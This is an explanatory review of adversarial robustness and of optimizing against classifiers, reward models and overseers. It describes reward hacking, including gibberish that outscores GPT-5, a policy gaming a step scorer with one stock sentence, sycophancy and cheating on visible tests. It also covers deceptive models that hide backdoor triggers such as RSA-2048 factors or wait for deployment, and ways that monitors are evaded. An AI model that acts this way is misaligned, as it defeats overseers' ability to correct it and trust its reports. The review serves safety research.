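For someone who wants to maximize a score, it matters more that a search can find these mistakes. On each of the 1,008 images, at least one highly robust network favors a class that at least half of the participants rejected. The images came from a generator of natural-looking pictures, so restricting an optimizer to such a generator would not remove the mistakes. But the search rewarded disagreement with a second network. A search that only raised one network's "lion" score might more often end at pictures that everyone calls lions.

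#### Networks that the search did not target

The 17 further networks had no part in making the images, so their results were not fixed at 50%. They ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Chance agreement is 50% with two choices, so the networks' average was a little over halfway from chance to the agreement between two people. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because Reznik and colleagues chose the images to divide networks of the same general kind, not people. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

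The four original networks did about as well as the 17 on images made without using those four. This supports the finding from metamers that many errors are specific to a single network. It also means that testing a network on images aimed at other networks will miss many of the errors that a search aimed at that network would find.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. With only 17, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%, so a trend should have been visible if robustness on this benchmark were the main factor that makes networks' boundaries match people's.

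### How both results can hold

Suppose an attacker gradually changes a photograph of a dog into something like a cat. A robust network switches its answer from dog to cat when the change reaches size 10, and people switch theirs at size 20. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is roughly the one that Gaziv and colleagues measured. An attack of size 30 fools both, which an experiment like theirs would count as agreement. At size 15, the network classifies the image as a cat while people still see a dog, and a search for disagreement is meant to find images like this one. The network and people respond to the same features but put the boundary in different places.

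An attack that transfers to people shows that the network shares some human sensitivities, and adversarial training clearly strengthens these. Such transfer is much weaker evidence of exactly where the network's category boundary lies, especially outside the perturbation budget used in training, where adversarial training does not directly constrain the boundary.

The type of training may also explain part of the difference. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with the leaderboard's L∞ budget of 4/255. The networks that fooled people had been trained with L2 budgets, and Gaziv and colleagues found that L∞-trained networks were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen animal. Kang and colleagues found that L2 training also carried over better to unfamiliar attacks. Repeating the 2026 experiment with L2-trained networks would show whether their boundaries are closer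 to people's or whether attacks made with them are only more effective.

### When people are fooled too

These experiments use human answers as the standard, but in some of them people give answers that seem wrong. If a slightly altered photograph of a dog looks like a cat to people, a network that labels it "cat" matches the human answer. That label is correct if the concept is "picture that looks like a cat" but wrong if the concept is "photograph taken of a cat".

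Very small changes to an image also influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit. For example, they used several networks to alter one picture of an omelette towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 levels per pixel value, people chose the version altered towards the category in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when naming what was in a single altered image, even with changes of 16 levels.

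Earlier experiments disagreed about how closely people's labels for adversarial images match a network's. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict the labels machines give, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. This criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, but it is a good reason to distrust high agreement rates when people choose from a short list of labels.

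People also disagree with one another about category boundaries. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 participants classified nearly 20,000 digit-like images, generated near networks' category boundaries, in 123,000 trials. The purpose was to find images on which people disagree, such as a shape between a 3 and a 5. A classifier may have no single human boundary to match for these images. But ordinary differences between people do not explain the results of Reznik and colleagues, because their networks agreed with individual participants less than participants agreed with each other.

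The comparison between targeted networks and people is incomplete, because researchers can't compute gradients through a person's brain and so can't target a person in the same way. A search aimed at one person might find images that this person misjudges and everyone else judges correctly. Feather and colleagues doubt that such idiosyncrasies are unavoidable, because changes to a network's training and design substantially reduce them. It is fairer to compare people with the 17 networks that the search did not target, and those networks still do worse than people.

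Even a classifier that matched quick human judgments perfectly would not be safe to optimize against, because it would give high scores to whatever fools people at a glance, and an optimizer could find such inputs. This was part of Dai's worry about labels. Careful examination should give better labels, but the experiments used brief viewing, so they don't show how much it would correct people's mistakes.

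### Classifiers that model the image

A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to tell classes apart. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, built generative classifiers from text-to-image models. To classify an image, they added random noise to it and had the model remove the noise given the description "A bad photo of a dog", then repeated this with "cat" and every other class. They chose the class whose description gave the reconstruction closest to the original.

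They compared three of these classifiers with 52 ordinary ones and with 90 people, on 17 collections of unusual images such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Some images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A classifier based on Google's Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 21%.

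The Imagen classifier's errors were also the most similar to people's. Jaini and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means two observers get exactly the same images right and wrong. Imagen scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the ResNet-50 and 0.26 for a much larger ordinary network. People agreed with each other substantially more than Imagen agreed with them. The generative classifiers were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated images.

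A preference for shape does not guarantee sensible high-scoring images. Feather and colleagues tested two ordinary networks whose training discouraged reliance on texture, and their late-stage metamers were just as unrecognisable as before. Generative models, which learn what each class looks like, offer more hope because they can, in principle, give static a low score for every class. A network that only compares classes is not directly trained to do this. But Golan and colleagues warn that, in practice, generative models often assign high likelihood to images that share only simple statistics, such as average colour, with the training images.

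The searches by Golan and colleagues are the most direct test. For digits, when the search started from static and required a generative model and an ordinary network to disagree, it almost always produced a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's classification. Of the nine models they tested, the generative model best predicted people's answers. It did not scale to photographs, so for CIFAR-10 they used a hybrid network trained both to classify images and to model them. The hybrid was the best of seven models overall, but on just the images designed to make models disagree, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. Neither the generative model nor the hybrid predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did.

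Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training could shape category boundaries where adversarial training gives no guidance, but they note that nobody has tested this on ImageNet with controversial images, the kind that exposed the robust classifiers' errors. The distorted pictures that Jaini and colleagues used are unusual, but nobody had optimized them to fool the classifier.

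## Adversarially trained text classifiers and reward models under optimization

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose scores few people have a practical reason to maximize. AI developers routinely maximize scores of text, because they train chatbots to score highly on reward models. Text also has no natural perturbation budget, because a single edit can reverse its meaning. Anyone who trains a text classifier adversarially therefore needs another way to decide which attacks are valid.

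### An injury classifier for fiction

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a classifier that would catch any injury to a character in a story, however it was described. Paul Christiano proposed the project, having argued in 2018 that adversarial training would probably work at sufficient scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presented it as a direct test of how many examples an AI needs before it learns where people draw the boundary of a category, a question that had mostly been left to philosophy.

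A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A much smaller classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the language model generated another sentence. The important error was letting an injury through, which is a false positive if the concept is "harmless continuation".

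The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets, a tenth of them injurious. The team then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the results of each:

- Contractors wrote about 1,500 snippets by hand while watching the score. They could submit one if they thought it described an injury and the classifier put the probability below 5%.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept about 12,500 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
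- Contractors produced another 4,900 snippets with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, judged by the gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

A contractor using the tool follows the score downhill much as PGD does, but also checks that the injury is still there.

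Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure of the original classifier by hand, and 13 minutes with the tool. For the classifier trained on all three attacks, they needed 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. Adversarial training therefore about doubled the time needed to find a failure, but contractors with the tool needed only six minutes more on the adversarially trained classifier than unaided contractors had needed on the original.

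For actual use, the team lowered the threshold as far as they could before raters noticed a loss of quality, ending at about 0.2% rather than 5%. The system then rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences it was offered, but raters still preferred the filtered text in about 49% of comparisons. On 100,033 new snippets, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that described injuries. The original did as well as the adversarially trained versions, so the low failure rate on ordinary text came from the strict threshold and not from adversarial training.

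Redwood also estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random snippets would cost about $10,000, while a contractor using the tool found one for about $8. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's advantage, because contractors could write sentences that the language model would never have produced.

#### What still got through

Most of the contractors' later successes were borderline. In one, a character meets her dead mother in the afterlife and sees her father there too, which only implies that he has died. Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. After publication, one member of the team spent about 40 minutes on a snippet in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the strict thresholds.

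Redwood later said it regretted the misleadingly positive tone of its first public account. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random text or removed the worst failures. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot the style of the contractors' attacks, as happened with the fooling images of 2014.

The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, either. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and often missed injuries because it did not understand the sentence. The instructions had steered contractors towards borderline cases, and the team had retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool. These are good reasons to expect better results from a modern classifier. But adversarial training only doubled the time contractors needed to find an attack, which is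 hardly an obstacle to a program that scores hundreds of thousands of candidates.

AI companies also use classifiers as gates to block misuse. These are heavily optimized against only when someone attacks them, whereas a reward model is optimized against this way in every training run.

### How true reward rises and then falls

In reinforcement learning, a language model called the policy writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher reward-model score means a lower true reward.

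Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when that stage begins. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

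They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. The unit is the nat. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. When the search picks the best of n answers, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results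 for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak in true quality, but simple noise in the proxy cannot explain why there was a peak. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting for higher scores would keep raising average true quality, at half the rate of the score. Either the noise had a different distribution, or the search was reaching answers that the proxies systematically misjudged.

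These were GPT-3 models, and the judge was itself a reward model. None of the proxies had adversarial training, so the curve is a baseline. A successful defense should move the peak much further out or remove it.

### What a limit on drift can do

Most developers don't rely on the reward model alone. They subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximizes its score minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting model. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the standard formula for the policy that does this perfectly:

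π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/λ),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of producing x and R(x) is the score. If the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, only their scores decide between them. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher ends up about 22,000 times as common as its rival, whether it is better or just exploits an error.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with automatic checkers, points out that the penalty limits how far a policy drifts but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that an exploit stays rare only if the exploit was rare to begin with and the drift is small. If the starting model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a policy that drifts by 0.1 nats can produce it in at most about 1% of answers, but one that drifts by 6 nats can produce it in nearly half.

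Picking the best of 1,000 answers also produces a drift of about 6 nats, but it can make any answer at most 1,000 times as likely, so it can raise the exploit's share only to one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they thought this might depend on their training settings. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty keeps the policy from improving much on the starting model, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different restraint, but warns that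 its theory covers only certain kinds of exploitation.

Limiting how far a model can drift from its starting point makes a flawed target safer by weakening the search, without making the target more accurate. This protection shrinks as developers seek larger improvements over the starting model.

### Recent scorers without a defense

Reward models have improved greatly since 2022, but two experiments from 2026 found that optimization still defeats them.

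#### Reasoning steps that only sound right

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only these scores as the reward. They then judged the results against the competition's known answers.

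With one scorer, from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the team had the policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from style.

With the other scorer, from Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's scorer looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so this sentence earned full reward because it contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

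Tiwari and colleagues had also used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens (word fragments) that would raise each scorer's scores for faulty solutions. The string for a small Skywork scorer raised the average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method failed against Qwen's scorer, whose scores fell. Yet ordinary training exploited Qwen's scorer most completely, so its resistance to the gradient attack did not show that it was safe to optimize against.

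The policy could solve hardly any of these problems at first, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them. A stronger policy or easier problems might have produced real progress alongside the exploitation. The team also reports no setting for a drift penalty, so it is unclear how much a strict penalty would have helped.

#### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that scores highly despite being far from normal language. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning but scrambled its output before the reward model scored it. In one version, a fixed random table replaced every token with another, so a fluent answer reached the reward model as nonsense. The language model received only the score, and gradually learned which outputs would score highly after scrambling.

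The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

| Text scored | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled output before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled output after training | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model correctly gives ordinary nonsense a low score, so testing it on random text would not have revealed the problem. The winning answers consist of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. Zhang and colleagues did not ask independent raters to judge them, but they are clearly not five-sentence stories about a girl and her dog. Another version of the attack also depended on length, with answers that scored about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048.

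The attackers used no drift penalty, and an ordinary policy with one would be much less likely to produce this gibberish. Suppose a fluent model gives each token of the gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A 2,048-token answer then has a negative log-probability of about 14,000 nats. If the penalty adds up over the whole answer, even a weight of 0.01 would subtract 141 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. Repetition weakens this protection, because repeated text is easy to predict. At that weight, the gain would exceed the penalty if the average probability of a token rose above roughly 28%.

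This experiment shows that a leading reward model gives some of its highest scores to nonsense, but not that normal training would find that nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on their examples as a defense but did not test it.

### Adversarial training of a reward model

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adversarially trained reward models and models that rank search results. They used pairs of answers that people had already compared. An attack succeeds if editing the rejected answer makes it outscore the preferred one, or if inserting an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer raises its score. They assumed that such edits never really improve an answer, so nobody has to label the edited text.

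Their best method combined several attacks during training. It altered characters and words at random, swapped tokens using gradients, inserted unrelated sentences and perturbed the numbers that represent each token inside the network. Training penalized the reward model whenever an altered text scored higher than the original. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The average number of edits is in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits.

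| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The defense barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons, unlike adversarial training on images. But it mostly just slowed attacks down, as Redwood's had. It helped least against an attack that swaps in words that fit the context, which was not part of the training. Of the three attacks that edit an answer word by word, this one produces the most readable text, so its output is probably the closest to what a fluent policy would write.

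Using larger models did not solve the problem either. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of reward model from the Skywork family, which Zhang and colleagues had also fooled. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, these models had received no adversarial training. The middle size was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences became more effective as model size increased.

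#### The effect on reinforcement learning

The team then trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model against reward models of the same size. Each run scored roughly 330,000 answers in a single pass through the training prompts, with a drift penalty of 0.01 or 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash, another AI model, compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts.

With the higher penalty, the judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With the lower penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. These differences are statistically significant, and the adversarially trained reward models also led to less drift.

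This is direct evidence that adversarial training can improve a reward model as an optimization target, but the optimization was mild. With the lower penalty, even the policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the starting model, by 55.5% to 39.2%, so overoptimization had not yet cancelled its gains. If robustness mattered more when the policy was less constrained, the advantage from adversarial training should have grown when the team halved the penalty. It shrank instead, though that could be chance. An AI judge may also share some of the reward models' biases, and would then miss the exploits that matter most.

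### An adversary that learns as a policy does

Editing finished answers poorly simulates reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new answers and learns from every score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used a more realistic adversary. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores by exploiting errors in a fixed reward model. At the same time, they trained a small network, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity.

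The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high score alone doesn't identify one. Beigi and colleagues therefore rate each of the Hacker's answers by

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of the preferred one, and S is 0.2. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the Hacker's answer becomes a training example of an exploit.

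The team then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on the reward multiplied by a power, usually the square, of the Auditor's confidence that the answer was genuine. In a test on high-scoring answers, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. Multiplying the average rewards by the squares of these confidences gives about 0.72 and 0.04.

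The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means cheating to pass a program's visible tests, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
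| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on answers that divide an ensemble | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The drift penalty reduced both exploitation and usefulness, which is the dilemma described above. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers is adversarial training in the usual sense. It did better than the penalty on every measure, and better than a less targeted adversary on both measures of exploitation, but nearly a third of programs still cheated. The Auditor did much better, probably because the reward model's internal activity contains information that its single score leaves out. Even with the Auditor, the policy cheated almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

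Beigi and colleagues justify freezing the Auditor by arguing that the final policy exerts milder pressure on it than the Hacker, which was trained to evade detection. This is doubtful for two reasons. The final policy's drift penalty was 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the Hacker, so the final policy was freer to move away from normal answers. The final policy also earns more whenever the Auditor's confidence rises, which indirectly rewards evasion. When the team trained a Hacker on this same combined reward, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 but remained well above zero.

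The Auditor is also much weaker on exploits it has not seen. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. An Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 on programs that cheat, compared with 0.84 for one trained on cheating programs. Tseng and colleagues' Go defenses similarly stopped the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones. Beigi and colleagues do not report the comparable test of training a new Hacker against the frozen Auditor.

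## Relaxed adversarial training

The adversaries described so far, from projected gradient descent to the Hacker, all had to produce an input on which the model fails. But some failures happen only on inputs that nobody can produce during training. Paul Christiano therefore proposed having the adversary describe the kind of input that would cause a failure, which is easier than producing one.

### Triggers that nobody can build

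RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody knew when Christiano chose it as an illustration. A computer can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second by multiplying them, but finding the pair was far beyond anyone's computing power.

A model might behave well unless its input contains the two prime factors of a number too large for the adversary to factor. The adversary could understand the model's code perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave, so adversarial training would have nothing to penalize. After deployment, the model would misbehave as soon as it read a document containing the primes.

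*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A model that reads web pages could wait for pages from the year 2030. An adversary can type a false date, but can't easily invent everything else those pages will contain. Another of Hubinger's triggers is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not even have shown that any input would set off the trigger.

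Hubinger mainly worries about a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because it aims to do something else once deployed, and so looks for signs that training is over. A dishonest developer could also plant a trigger, as in the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Even without bad intent, a reward model might misjudge answers about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can write a realistic example to test it on.

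Even when an adversary could find a failure, the search may take too long. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A search of just over a year would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing would add only about ten more. The world is far more varied than any training run, so failures that the search missed would keep appearing.

### Acceptability and pseudo-inputs

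Christiano's plan requires only that the model always behave "acceptably", which is a lower standard than behaving well on every input. Hubinger quotes two conditions that this standard has to meet. The first is that people should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard training problem much harder.

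A model can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful, and still be acceptable. For example, a model that keeps a company's accounts is acceptable if it gets a forecast wrong, but not if it hides the error from the auditors. Hubinger suggests that the standard might include not deceiving people and being corrigible, which roughly means letting people correct the model or switch it off. A model that is unsure whether an action is acceptable can usually decline to act, which leaves a wide margin. Christiano relied on a similar margin in 2018 when he hoped that a model could stay well clear of anything irreversibly destructive.

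A pseudo-input is a description of a situation, used in place of a concrete input. For example, an adversary that has read the model's code can immediately write down "a document that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048." Christiano again sets two conditions. It must still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on a permitted pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

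The two conditions conflict if the adversary may describe anything it likes. Every model fails by definition on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", so a safe model would get the same penalty as a dangerous one. Christiano would therefore forbid that description while allowing those of the form "an input that contains X". A perturbation budget has a similar problem if it lets an attacker turn a dog into a cat, because even a correct classifier would then be marked wrong.

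Someone has to work out what the model would do on inputs that fit a description, because the model can't be run on the description itself. Christiano thinks this requires an overseer considerably smarter than the model. Amplification is meant to provide one, for example by letting a person consult the model many times while working through a question.

### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger turned the proposal into a penalty that developers could add to a model's training loss. It uses these symbols:

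- M is the model, which takes an input x and chooses an action.
- Amp(M) is the amplified overseer. In the simplest version, it is a person who answers questions with M's help.
- α is a pseudo-input, and α(x) is true if the input x fits the description.
- Adv(M) is the pseudo-input that the adversary proposes. Amp(M) also plays the adversary, by answering the question of where M is especially likely to behave unacceptably.
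- C(M, x) is true if M behaves unacceptably on x.
- P_M(A | B) is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of A, given B.

With α = Adv(M), and with "x ~ deploy" meaning that x comes from the inputs M will meet in use, the penalty is

L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ~ deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy).

The first factor is the probability that the described situation arises, and the second is the probability that M behaves unacceptably if it does. Hubinger started with a simpler penalty, which was 1 if the overseer judged M unacceptable on the description and 0 otherwise. That version needed a rule to exclude unfair descriptions, which is mostly unnecessary in the new version because the penalty for such descriptions is usually small. For a safe model, "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone" has a second factor of 1 but a first factor close to zero, so the penalty is close to zero.

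The weighting also shrinks the penalty for rare triggers. Suppose the overseer expects one input in a billion to contain the factors of RSA-2048, and is 99% sure that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is about one in a billion, which would hardly affect training. Hubinger mentions a variant that treats deployment as one fixed set of inputs. If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the factors will appear anywhere in that set, the penalty rises to about 0.2.

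If the overseer's probabilities are right, the product is the probability that an input fits the description and M fails on it. This can't exceed M's total probability of failure, and equals it whenever the description covers every failure. The description "any input at all" covers every failure, so it maximizes the product even though it contains no information.

The adversary is therefore useful only if it helps the overseer. Hubinger acknowledges that when the adversary's description is vague, finding failures depends entirely on the overseer's probability estimates, but he gives two reasons to keep the adversary. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check, and they can train it separately by rewarding descriptions on which the overseer expects a failure.

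### A million acceptable steps

Some unacceptable models fail at random with a small probability, without any trigger. If training and deployment inputs are independent draws from the same source, the training record limits how often such a model can fail. Hubinger calculates this limit for a model that behaved acceptably on all n training steps and will run for m more.

Let p be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably on any one step. Before training, assume that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n + 1)p^n, which is concentrated near 1. The chance that all m deployment steps are acceptable is the average of p^m over this density, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

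m / (n + m + 1).

The risk is about 1% with a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, 50% with a million of each, and 99% with a million training steps and 100 million deployment steps. Keeping it near 1% requires about a hundred times as many training steps as the model will ever run in deployment, which is impractical for a widely used system.

The risk is much lower if irreparable harm requires more than one failure. By Hubinger's rough approximations, the 1% risk drops to about one in 10,000 if it takes two failures at any time, and to about one in 100 million if the two must be consecutive.

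Hubinger gets nearly the same formula, m/(n + m), for a deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment. Such a model might misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of surviving training but often enough to succeed at least once afterwards. The formula is its chance of misbehaving in deployment if it chooses the rate that best balances these aims.

The calculation fails for RSA-2048, because a model triggered by the factors can distinguish the two kinds of input. It also fails for an optimization target, because an optimizer's inputs don't come from the same source as the training data.

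### What has to go right

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary, the judge of acceptability and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), an overseer built from the model under examination, M. If M is deceptive, it may mislead the person consulting it. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests using an older, trusted version of M to examine newer ones. The checks must be frequent enough that no new version becomes able to fool the old one between checks, but nobody knows how many training steps that would take. When a check finds unacceptable behaviour, developers can trace when it began with a binary search over the saved versions, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions. They would then retrain from just before that point.

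Even a trustworthy overseer might not succeed. Hubinger lists four conditions for that, where ε is the highest acceptable risk:

- If the overseer puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below ε, the true probability is below ε.
- For every model whose true probability is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
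- Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

#### Calibration

The overseer has to estimate how a model would behave on inputs the overseer can't sample, such as documents containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger thinks this may be possible because a model's behaviour shouldn't depend on a condition the model can't test. The overseer therefore only needs to consider conditions the model can detect, and it should know about those because it has access to everything the model knows.

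The overseer also has to know how often each condition will arise, which depends on the world as well as the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request has three unusual properties, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample requests. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in about eight of every trillion requests. If they always occur together, they appear in two of every 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The overseer can't find out which is true by studying the model, unless the model has learned how the properties are related.

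The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimating a model's behaviour from its internal structure. One of its rules is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. Estimates based on internal structure could provide a training signal for relaxed adversarial training, where the adversary would propose families of inputs with high estimated risk. But an early method for estimating low probabilities did worse than a standard sampling technique. Also, no family of inputs that an adversary could describe in advance would give the true factors of RSA-2048 more than a tiny probability.

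#### Transparency

Hubinger expects bad models to be fairly easy to reject, because an overseer who doesn't understand a model should be unsure about it, and that uncertainty is enough reason to withhold approval. The hard part is producing a model that performs well and that the overseer can understand well enough to be nearly certain it is acceptable.

The overseer would need to know more about M's workings than M does. Hubinger describes three ways to gain this knowledge, which developers would probably have to combine: inspecting the finished model, rewarding it during training for being easy to understand, and starting with an architecture that is easier to understand. If none of these gives enough insight into competitive models, Hubinger sees little chance that the scheme will work.

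Transparency is harder to rely on once it guides training. Christiano warns that after many rounds, training might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If people are at all unsure of their methods and use them to find a potential catastrophe, Christiano would treat it as a near miss and rethink the project instead of training the failure away.

Some unsafe models would pass every test of their present behaviour. One might be harmless only because it hasn't yet generated a harmful plan, which it could do with more time or information. Another might have learned to predict what the overseer objects to, and misbehave only when it predicts that the overseer will approve.

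### The overseer's concept as a target

Relaxed adversarial training penalizes a model whenever the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour, so training searches for models that the overseer approves of. "Unacceptable" has no exact definition, so the overseer, whether a person, a model or both, relies on a learned concept of it that can be wrong. Because training optimizes against this concept, a method intended to make learned concepts robust depends on the overseer's concept already being robust.

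An overseer can be right about 99% of the strategies it approves and still be a poor target for optimization. If deception earns a higher reward than honest work, training will favour strategies from the 1% that the overseer wrongly approves, just as the input that a dog classifier scores highest can be something other than a dog.

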